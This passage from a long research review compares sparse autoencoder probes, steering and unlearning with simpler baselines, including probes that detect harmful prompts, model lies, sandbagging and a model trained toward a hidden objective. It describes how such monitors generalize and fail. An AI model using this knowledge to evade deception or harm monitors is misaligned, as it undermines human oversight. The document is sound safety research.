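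The falling scores are more likely to come from a problem with the measures than from a real decline, because SCR and TPP also did badly on the synthetic data, where the true quality was known. The decline could still be real if longer training spread each concept over more latents. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

The other measures could mostly distinguish very different SAEs, but often not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and compared the differences between variants with the noise from seeds and checkpoints. Only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the variants. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were the overall RAVEL score and two settings of the newer sparse probing. With the older one-latent probing, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds.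 New SAE designs often differ by about as little as these variants do, so a researcher who trains each design once may prefer one only because of its seed.

Chanin found the 113-dataset form of sparse probing the most reliable measure overall, and attributes this to its larger set of tasks and more careful fitting of the probes. But because it uses only the encoder, the SAE with the shuffled decoder scored 0.881, the same as the original SAE.

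## Sparse autoencoder probes compared with linear probes

*SAEBench* uses sparse probing to compare SAEs with each other. This leaves open whether detecting a concept requires an SAE, since a linear probe can be trained on the raw activations. Several teams have trained SAE probes and linear probes on the same labelled examples and compared them on new text.

### Why latents might make better probes

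An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and the reconstruction error shows that they lose some. An SAE probe can outperform a linear probe on the activation only if the latents make a good classifier easier to find.

Researchers expected sparse autoencoder probes to outperform linear probes when labelled examples are scarce. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe can separate 20 training examples perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which depend on chance patterns in the sample. A probe on a few latents has fewer ways to overfit, especially if each latent represents a concept.

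They also expected SAE probes to have an advantage on out-of-distribution data. Suppose the harmful prompts in a training set happen to be longer than the harmless ones. A linear probe may learn a direction that mixes harm with length, and it will then miss short harmful prompts. If the SAE has separate latents for harm and length, a probe limited to one latent can use only one of them, and the latent for harm should predict the labels better.

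Most studies choose the latents by mean difference, the shortcut that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons. If $\mu_i^{+}$ is the average value of latent i over the positive training examples and $\mu_i^{-}$ its average over the negative ones, the latent's score is

$$s_i = |\mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-}|$$

The classifier on the top k latents is usually a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on its weights.

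Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that latents differ in scale and the score favours those with larger activations. A latent that fires at 2 on 90% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones has averages of 1.8 and 0.2, so it scores 1.6. Another that fires at 20 on 60% of positives and 50% of negatives has averages of 12 and 10, so it scores 2.0 and ranks higher, although it hardly separates the classes. Rescaling the latents helps when k is below about 32 and matters less above that.

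### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and deliberately included hard ones, such as recognizing headlines that ran on a newspaper's front page and judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. Easier tasks include identifying whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a place is in Manhattan.

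The main experiments used the activation at the last token of each text, taken from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the methods without an SAE did best. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

The study compared SAE probes with five methods that work on raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. It tested up to ten settings for each method. Every SAE probe was a logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents.

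With so many SAEs and settings, some SAE probe will look best on almost any test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task as a practitioner would have to, before seeing the test data. They picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, then measured its AUROC on the test set. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and used the difference in test AUROC to measure how much SAE probes add to the other methods.

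This difference can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. The practitioner picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score and gets a test score 0.02 lower than logistic regression would have given.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't find this surprising, because a linear probe with plenty of data can already find a good direction. They then turned to conditions where they expected SAEs to do better.

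### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

The first condition limited the training set to sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples, and the second varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes to the toolkit brought no meaningful average gain at any size or ratio.

In the third, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. They couldn't use validation data with wrong labels to choose the best method, so they compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe, which used 128 latents from the smallest dictionary. The SAE probe showed no meaningful advantage at any noise level.

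In the harder conditions, SAE probes had the best validation score on as many as 40 tasks. But picking them did not improve test results on average, so their higher validation scores were not a reliable sign of better test performance.

Choosing better SAEs might help a little. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width hardly mattered, but that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that many public SAEs are too sparse. Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest available L0 for the tests above. They also compared eight SAE types published between late 2023 and late 2024, this time on Gemma 2 2B. The newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

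### Shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the probes for eight tasks on 300 examples that differed in kind from the training data. Two of the test sets were harder tests of grammar and logical entailment. Three changed the language of the text, and three altered the spelling of people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generalized better than the SAE probe overall.

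They looked for the cause in three tasks where the SAE probe had done badly. One language model described the eight latents in each probe, and another ranked them by relevance to the task. If irrelevant latents were the problem, removing them should have fixed the probe. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third task seemed to need all eight latents. These gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift.

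The relevant latents were often too narrow. For example, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", omitted this difference between languages.

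This test was less favourable to SAEs than the earlier ones in one respect. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that a higher L0 gives better probes, but they chose an SAE with an L0 of 114 because descriptions of its latents were already available.

Latents can also change when only the presentation of a request changes. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, added irrelevant sentences or formatting around 1,000 prompts and recorded which latents consistently rose or fell. In all 27 SAEs tested, these additions changed the latents more than small edits to punctuation or wording did. They then trained safety classifiers on the latents of two models and held the classifiers fixed. The consistently shifting latents contributed about twice as much to the change in a classifier's score as the latents with the largest weights. A probe on latents can therefore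 change its classification of a request whose meaning has not changed. Raw activations also change with presentation, so this explains the poor transfer of SAE probes only if linear probes are less affected.

### Reading every token

The tests so far used only the last token of a text. An SAE makes it easy to also use the other tokens through max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value across the text. This suits latents because each one is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text. A single dimension of the raw activation mixes many features, so its maximum could come from any of them.

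*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known result in favour of SAE probes, which relied on max-pooling. The Anthropic team trained classifiers on synthetic examples to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons. On a test set translated into other languages and encodings, the classifier on SAE latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on raw activations. On prompts written by people, the classifier on raw activations did slightly better. The team described the work as preliminary and noted that the SAE had been trained on extra biology text, which improved most of its scores.

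Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the comparison lacked a strong enough opponent. They built a probe that can read every token of the raw activations by learning two vectors, $q$ and $v$. With $x_t$ as the activation at token t, its output is

$$\sum_t w_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{\,q \cdot x_s}}$$

The vector $v$ measures the concept at each token, and $q$ determines each token's weight. Suppose a text has three tokens, $v$ gives readings of −1, −1 and 2, and $q$ gives scores of 0, 0 and 3. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91. Because the probe has learned to attend to the informative third token, its output is 1.73, while a plain average of the readings would be zero.

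The comparison covered 60 randomly chosen datasets. SAE probes on the last token beat the last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%. When both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either the last token or the whole text, and the baselines included the attention-pooled probe, the figure fell to 8.7%. This drop is only about half a dozen datasets, but it suggests that much of the apparent advantage of SAEs came from using more of the text.

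The same doubt applies to a favourable result from OpenAI. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o. They used it to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat linear probes on the last token, except on sentiment, where the last token seems to hold most of the information. They did not include an attention-pooled probe.

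Tillman and Mossing also tested a strong baseline in which the monitor adds a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and a linear probe reads the last token. The model gathers the relevant information at that token before answering. This probe needed less labelled data than the SAE probe and matched its performance when data were plentiful. The method takes extra computation because the model has to process the question, so Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when that isn't practical.

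SAE probes transferred worse than ordinary last-token probes in two of the four tests on shifted data, most clearly when trained on English and tested on other languages. This result agrees with the "living room" latent but not with Anthropic's result on translated prompts. One possible reason is that OpenAI's SAE had no extra training on text related to the task.

### Harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a closer study of one safety task, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included text meant to get past the model's refusals, and these counted as harmful even if the model answered them. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count.

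The training set had 4,046 prompts. For the out-of-distribution test, Smith and colleagues collected 3,850 prompts from other sources and disguised them in ways absent from the training set. They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data and a probe on one or a few latents to do better on the out-of-distribution prompts.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 out-of-distribution. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data well. A combination of about 20 latents fitted the training data and also worked on new prompts of the same kind but, contrary to the team's prediction, did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set.

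The public SAEs for this model were not trained on its own conversations, so Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data. This closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent then performed nearly as well as the probe. Max-pooling helped only slightly, perhaps because the model already collects information about the request at the token that ends the user's turn.

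Another experiment removed the restriction to a few latents. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction of the activation and compared them with linear probes on the activation itself. The table gives the AUROC that this cost:

| SAE | Training data | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

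On familiar prompts, a linear probe performs almost equally well on the activation and on the original SAE's reconstruction of it. On the out-of-distribution set, the probe on the activation misranks about one in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while the probe on the reconstruction misranks about 49 in 1,000. The reconstruction therefore loses information that helps identify harm in unfamiliar prompts, and a test on familiar data would hardly have shown this. This loss matters more to the enumeration argument than which probe wins, because a list of dangerous features has to work on inputs that nobody tested.

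The linear probe achieved its near-perfect score after Smith and colleagues had used SAE latents to find and remove misleading differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. Without this cleaning, the probe would probably have learned some of those differences and transferred less well.

### Deception and rare examples

Smith and colleagues also report that Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for deception, tried SAE probes for deceptive behaviour in 2025 and found that linear probes did better. The results were closer in a later comparison, *Beyond Liars' Bench*, in which Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained the same kinds of probe on activations of Gemma 2 27B and on the latents of an SAE for the same layer. They used 1,000 training examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested the probes on four other kinds of lie.

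The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression. The last two columns are for probes trained on half of each test set, which read the model's state after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive:

| What the model lies about | Activations | Latents | Activations, trained on test type | Latents, trained on test type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, as part of a game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
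| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Having hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Neither kind of probe transfers well. A probe that scores 0.35 does worse than guessing because it tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The kind of lie in the training data mattered much more than whether the probe used activations or latents, and using SAE latents did not keep probes from learning the wrong thing from that data.

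A team watching for deception in a deployed model might have very few examples of it to train a probe on. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this case, using 1 to 10 positive examples and hundreds or thousands of negative ones. They tested linear, attention-pooled and SAE probes, among others, on spam emails and on dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Using all the negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. For spam, adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made most probes worse.

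These averages pool several kinds of probe, so they measure the value of the extra examples, not of the latents. But they weaken the argument that SAEs are needed when positive examples are scarce, because a few positive examples and many ordinary negatives may be enough to train a useful probe. The extra negatives did not clearly help with spam in text messages, though Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern model.

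### New combinations of concepts

Linear probes can fail too, and superposition is a reason to expect this. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that when a model has more concepts than dimensions, a linear probe may not reliably read a concept even though the model represents it as a direction.

A small made-up case shows how. Let three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8) in a plane. In the training data, the first concept always occurs with the second, giving (1, 1), and otherwise the second occurs with the third, giving (−0.6, 0.2). The linear rule that separates these two points by the widest margin says that the first concept is present when

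$$2x_1 + x_2 > 1$$

This rule is perfect on the training data, where the left side is 3 with the first concept and −1 without it. When the first concept occurs with the third, the activation is (0.4, −0.8) and the left side is 0, so the probe wrongly classifies the first concept as absent. Someone who knew the three directions could still tell that it is present, because the first and third concepts are the only pair that adds up to this activation without negative amounts.

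In synthetic data built this way, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested linear probes, SAEs and older algorithms that search for the best sparse code for each activation separately. Given the true directions, this kind of search predicted the label for new combinations with about 97% accuracy, regardless of the number of concepts. When it had to learn the directions itself, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

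They then kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with the slower search. This barely helped, because many of the learned directions were wrong. Engels and colleagues had similarly found that a stronger encoding algorithm reduced reconstruction error only slightly in Gemma 2. The older algorithm is not a ready replacement, because it also learned poor directions when the synthetic data contained 5,000 concepts.

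The differences were small on real activations. Across eight text classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, the average accuracy was 94.6% for SAE latents, 95.6% for raw activations and 95.8% for the older algorithm. These tests didn't involve new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark for language models withholds known combinations from training. The linear probe's failure in the synthetic data might also occur in a real model, but these tests don't show whether it would.

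### What would a perfect SAE do?

Smith and colleagues give four possible explanations for their result:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not give a good sparse probe.
2. The right concepts may be simple, but the SAE learns them in a distorted form.
3. The dictionary may lack some of the directions the probe needs.
4. The SAE may represent misleading patterns as cleanly as the real signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real one.

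They suspect a mixture of these explanations. Distorted or missing directions would be a reason to build better SAEs, while the first explanation would suggest a deeper problem with the method. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on out-of-distribution data.

The reconstruction experiment helps to separate these explanations. A probe on the whole reconstruction isn't limited to a few latents, but it still lost up to 0.048 AUROC. A complicated concept alone would not cause that loss, so distorted or missing directions probably account for part of the gap.

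Sam Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, disputes that such tests measure the quality of an SAE. He would not be surprised if a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, still gave sparse probes that transferred no better than linear ones. He thinks the experiments test a more general idea, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He also thinks the arguments for that idea were never strong. If the idea is false, that counts against a use of interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular.

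Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and the 113-dataset study, replied that a complete and clean set of concepts should have done better. He would have accepted SAE probes that came close to linear ones. A large gap suggested to him that the SAE had missed the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a concept the model has or because the SAE was poor. The probing results were only one of several reasons his team gave SAE research a lower priority.

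Another commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues described a case between these two positions. The model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but has a slightly different boundary. An SAE that recovered this concept perfectly would still lose to a probe trained on human labels, because both are scored against those labels. The model's concept might be more useful to a safety researcher, since it should better predict what the model does. The commenter proposed testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as a refusal, instead of a human label.

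The study by Kantamneni and colleagues can also be criticised for probing only one layer. A model may represent one concept in a few clean directions at layer 10 and another at layer 30. A probe on 16 latents at layer 20 would miss both, while a probe on the raw activation could still combine many weak signals. A fairer test would allow a choice among several layers for every method. According to one reply to this objection, using a single layer does somewhat favour ordinary probes, but the predicted difference is small.

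Marks's argument is strongest against tests in which an algorithm picks the latents. Mean difference selects whichever latents separate the training examples, even if they reflect misleading patterns, and does not use their meanings. Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let people approve or reject latents based on their descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to this when they removed irrelevant latents, which produced modest gains.

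*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found larger gains from the same idea, using principal components instead of latents. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-played deception by Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. A language model read the examples at both extremes of each of the first 100 components and rated how well the contrast between them would carry over to new situations. Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on the 19 components with the highest rating.

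On reports that hid insider trading, this raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. The best subset found using labelled test examples reached 0.929. Taking the 19 components with the most variance did much worse, so the gain did not come just from using fewer directions. On sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the gain was smaller, from 0.606 to 0.662, and the best subset reached 0.832.

This supports the original hope that a few meaningful directions can transfer better than a full activation, at least when someone selects them for their meaning. The linear probe had much more room to improve here than in the DeepMind study, where it was already almost perfect. But principal components don't require an SAE, so the result shows that choosing directions by their descriptions is useful, not whether a learned dictionary would provide better ones.

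## Steering, unlearning and discovery compared with simpler methods

Every probing test starts from a concept that somebody has already named, such as harmful intent. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this accounts for many of the disappointing results. Classification, steering and unlearning act on a concept the researcher supplies, whereas discovery looks for an unknown one, such as what makes people click on a headline. They think simple methods are hard to beat when the concept is known, but SAEs do well when it isn't, because a dictionary provides thousands of candidates without the researcher having to specify what to look for.

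### Steering towards a named concept

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that its output moves towards some concept. The simplest way is to add a direction $d$ to the activation at each token:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A latent's decoder direction is a natural choice for $d$. In 2024 Anthropic used one to make a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, though a prompt can also get a chatbot to talk about a bridge.

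In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and several other methods. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a matching latent. For methods that need labelled data, language models wrote 144 examples per concept, half of them expressing it. They tested each steering method at 14 strengths on half of a set of ordinary instructions and scored its best strength on the other half.

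A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
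| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction from labelled examples) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 |

Difference of means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. It requires no training, yet it beat the SAE. A response scores at least 1 overall unless it gets a zero on one of the three criteria, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of its steered responses got a zero on at least one criterion.

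Wu and colleagues also used the labelled examples to pick a better latent for each concept. This raised the AUROC for detecting the concept from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Linear probes were among the best at detection and the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept evidently does not always work for making the model produce it.

Inaccurate descriptions may account for part of the SAEs' poor score. Wu and colleagues point out that automated descriptions tend to name individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. If a latent's description is wrong, the benchmark scores the latent on how well it produces a concept it never represented.

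### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

In the best-known reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) accept the benchmark but attribute the poor results to the choice of latents. They distinguish latents that mainly respond to the input from latents that mainly affect what the model writes next. To find the second kind, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most when fed directly into the model's output layer. They then give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), strongly amplify the latent, and measure the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked of those tokens. This increase is the latent's output score, and computing it takes one run of the model and no labelled data.

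One latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. Turning it up had no effect at first, then made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" were the previous word. A latent for hair at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81, and turning it up to the right strength produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Most high output scores were in the last third of the model, and few latents both responded to a word and promoted it.

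Arad and colleagues then reran the steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with filtered latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

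The filter helps, though less than comparing the first and third rows suggests. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared in the rerun, before any filtering. Arad and colleagues attribute this to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods' averages cover all of them. The filter doesn't improve steering towards concepts whose latents failed.

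Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, addressed the descriptions instead. They looked for latents whose firing predicted the tags that users gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. After dropping rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored close to what Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, but it stayed below prompting.

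This test again uses concepts that SAEs handle well. Prompting also did better on the tags than on the original concepts, so the tags were probably easier. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so matching latents to human labels was mostly enough to find ones that steer. This supports the suspicion that bad descriptions had hurt SAEs' performance.

Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting has a slightly unfair advantage over steering, since chat models are trained to follow instructions. This matters when testing whether a latent's description is right, because successful steering is good evidence that it is. It matters much less to someone who just wants to change the model's behavior, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of controlled damage.

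Choosing which latents to steer with remains a weak point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that no existing selection method steered consistently better as it used more of its top-ranked latents. Comparisons outside AxBench haven't favored SAEs either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B answers in. Difference of means scored 84.5 on it with raw activations and 42.3 with SAE latents, though the two versions used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

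The difference between detecting and producing a concept can, however, help in choosing which latents to ablate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranked the latents of Gemma 2 9B by how closely they aligned with a linear probe for truth and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings. Ablating latents from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones.

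Repeating the test with five seeds gave a smaller gap (10.5% against 5.9%), and the shared latents had been picked partly for their influence on the answer. Ablating these latents didn't make the model, which had been told to lie, more honest. It only made the model output "False" more often. Still, a good lie detector may not identify what makes the model lie.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning is a form of steering that suppresses latents to make the model lose some piece of knowledge. In 2024 Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this on knowledge about biological weapons. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, holding the relevant latents at fixed values worked less well than existing methods. SAEBench later used this set-up for its unlearning measure.

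Later results have been better, mostly on other problems. Peng, Movva and colleagues and the DeepMind team both point to work on image generators, where SAEs have looked promising for removing a concept. Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a language model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. They had little labelled data, and ablating latents worked better than the alternatives.

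Smith and colleagues at DeepMind counted that result as a real win, but on a convenient problem, because "is a regular expression" is the kind of simple concept an SAE should capture easily. They were bothered by how few such wins there were. They thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat the baselines.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

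The main evidence for the other half of Peng and Movva's argument comes from a 2025 study that Movva led. Movva and colleagues looked for concepts in texts that predict an outcome, such as how many readers engaged with a headline. They trained an SAE on embeddings of the texts, picked the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. They treated each description as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more engagement.

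They compared this with prompting a language model for hypotheses, with topic models and word counts, and with using the embedding's dimensions directly. The SAE version produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and human raters found them more helpful. Applied to data on which chatbot responses people prefer, the same approach revealed some unsafe preferences, including a high win rate for toxic responses.

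Peng, Movva and colleagues have a good explanation for why a flawed dictionary can still work for discovery. A latent for protests that misses a third of the headlines about protests would be a poor classifier. But once a researcher gets the idea from it, they can label the headlines for protests directly and test whether the idea holds without using the latent. Absorption and bad descriptions therefore waste some time but don't corrupt the conclusion. However, this check only covers concepts the SAE found, not the ones it missed, which are the concern for the enumeration argument.

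Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to study model behaviour in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They fed texts to Llama 3.3 70B, max-pooled the latents over each text, and looked for latents that fired in a larger share of one collection than another. Comparing responses from different chatbots, for instance, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. In the training data of the model Tulu 3, they found that maths prompts in a particular format co-occurred with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and that the model had learned this association.

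The baseline was a language model that read pairs of responses and proposed differences. The SAE found larger differences and used one-half to one-eighth as many tokens. The researchers also mixed 10 texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. The SAE found the planted patterns. The language model was given the texts in ten different orders and found the patterns in only some of those runs.

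This is probably the best case so far for SAEs in auditing, and two members of the DeepMind team, Smith and Nanda, worked on it. But the SAE belonged to a model that only read the text. Jiang and colleagues never looked inside Grok-4, so their success shows that latents are useful for describing text, which could be true even if they weren't features of any model under audit. The cost comparison counts tokens but leaves out the cost of training the SAE. About 4,000 of the 65,536 latents had no description, perhaps because the company that released the SAE had removed many of the harmful ones, which an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour would want most.

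### Faults in datasets

SAEs have also helped researchers notice problems in their own data. Smith and colleagues found that a latent for question marks was among the best at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the harmless set included questions while every harmful prompt was an instruction. This was one of the misleading differences they removed from their prompts, and they aren't sure they would have caught it without the SAE.

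Kantamneni and colleagues had two similar experiences with an SAE and then checked whether they had needed it. One involved CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and often seemed to be right. The combined vote of three language models differed from the label for a quarter of the 1,000 sentences checked. An ordinary logistic regression on the activations picked out the same kind of mislabelled sentence.

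The other dataset contained text written by people and by ChatGPT. A latent for punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe again revealed the flaw in the dataset, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when Kantamneni and colleagues ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

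In both cases they ran the ordinary probe after using the SAE to find the fault, which makes finding it with a probe look easier than it would have been. They also see an advantage in how an SAE splits the signal into several parts, often with existing descriptions, while a probe gives only one combined direction. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels. The SAE was therefore useful here, possibly saving considerable effort, but simpler tools could find the same faults.

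### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues reported one of the most cited practical successes of SAEs in their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits. They trained a classifier on biographies of professors and nurses in which gender predicted profession, and it was right only 63% of the time on balanced data. They then ranked the latents by their effect on the classifier, had a person mark those that concerned gender, and ablated them. With some further training, accuracy rose to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. SAEBench's SCR test is modeled on this experiment.

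A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, shows that the task is simple enough to do without an SAE. Its author deleted the pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new probe on the same biased data. The probe scored 93.7% at an earlier layer than the original experiment used and 86.5% at the original layer, still far above 63%.

The SAE method had itself relied heavily on single words. Before the further training, ablating all 55 marked latents gave 88.5%, while ablating only the ten that act on the token embeddings, before the model has processed any context, gave 85.6%. A dictionary of only word detectors would therefore have done well, and SAEs find single-word latents even in untrained networks. The post argues that researchers should try the method on concepts they care about for safety, such as whether a model does what people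 want or what looks good to them, rather than concluding that the method is bad.

### What a strong baseline counts against

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to work out what it was. Marks, who worked on the experiment, reports that semantic search over the training data was a good baseline for this task, where SAEs had looked like a strong tool. Semantic search finds passages by meaning and needs no access to the model's internals.

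Marks draws two lessons from cases where a simple method matches an SAE. The task was easier than it looked, so the SAE's success is weaker evidence that SAEs work, and fewer tasks require interpretability at all. Which lesson matters more depends on the baseline. A researcher who reads a probe's strongest examples to find a fault in a dataset is arguably still doing interpretability, so the result favors another interpretability tool over SAEs. Semantic search over training data doesn't interpret the model, and Marks treats its success almost entirely as evidence against the field in general. The same applies to a linear probe used only as a classifier.

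SAEs used for discovery also need to be compared with simpler methods. One commenter on the DeepMind post still expected SAEs to be useful for generating hypotheses, but pointed out that nobody had established whether they beat methods that need only a model's outputs and no compute-intensive training beforehand. Jiang and colleagues have since provided some evidence that SAEs can beat such methods, using baselines the researchers built themselves.

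Marks disagrees that discovery provides most of the value, and puts it at about 35%. He has more hope for cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might have one mechanism for stating what it believes and another for stating what its user already thinks, and the two could agree on every example anyone can label. There would then be no list of words to delete and no labelled set for training a probe. The word-deletion result made Marks less confident that the SAE method would work in such cases, but he still thinks few other methods could even be attempted. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up often, since a team willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put that effort into creating the missing data instead.

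## Whether a complete list of features is possible

The enumeration argument works only if the list of features is complete. Better training may fix some faults of current SAEs, such as absorption. But the list may still be incomplete, because a model may represent far more rare concepts than any dictionary can hold, and because some of its features aren't single directions.

### Rare concepts

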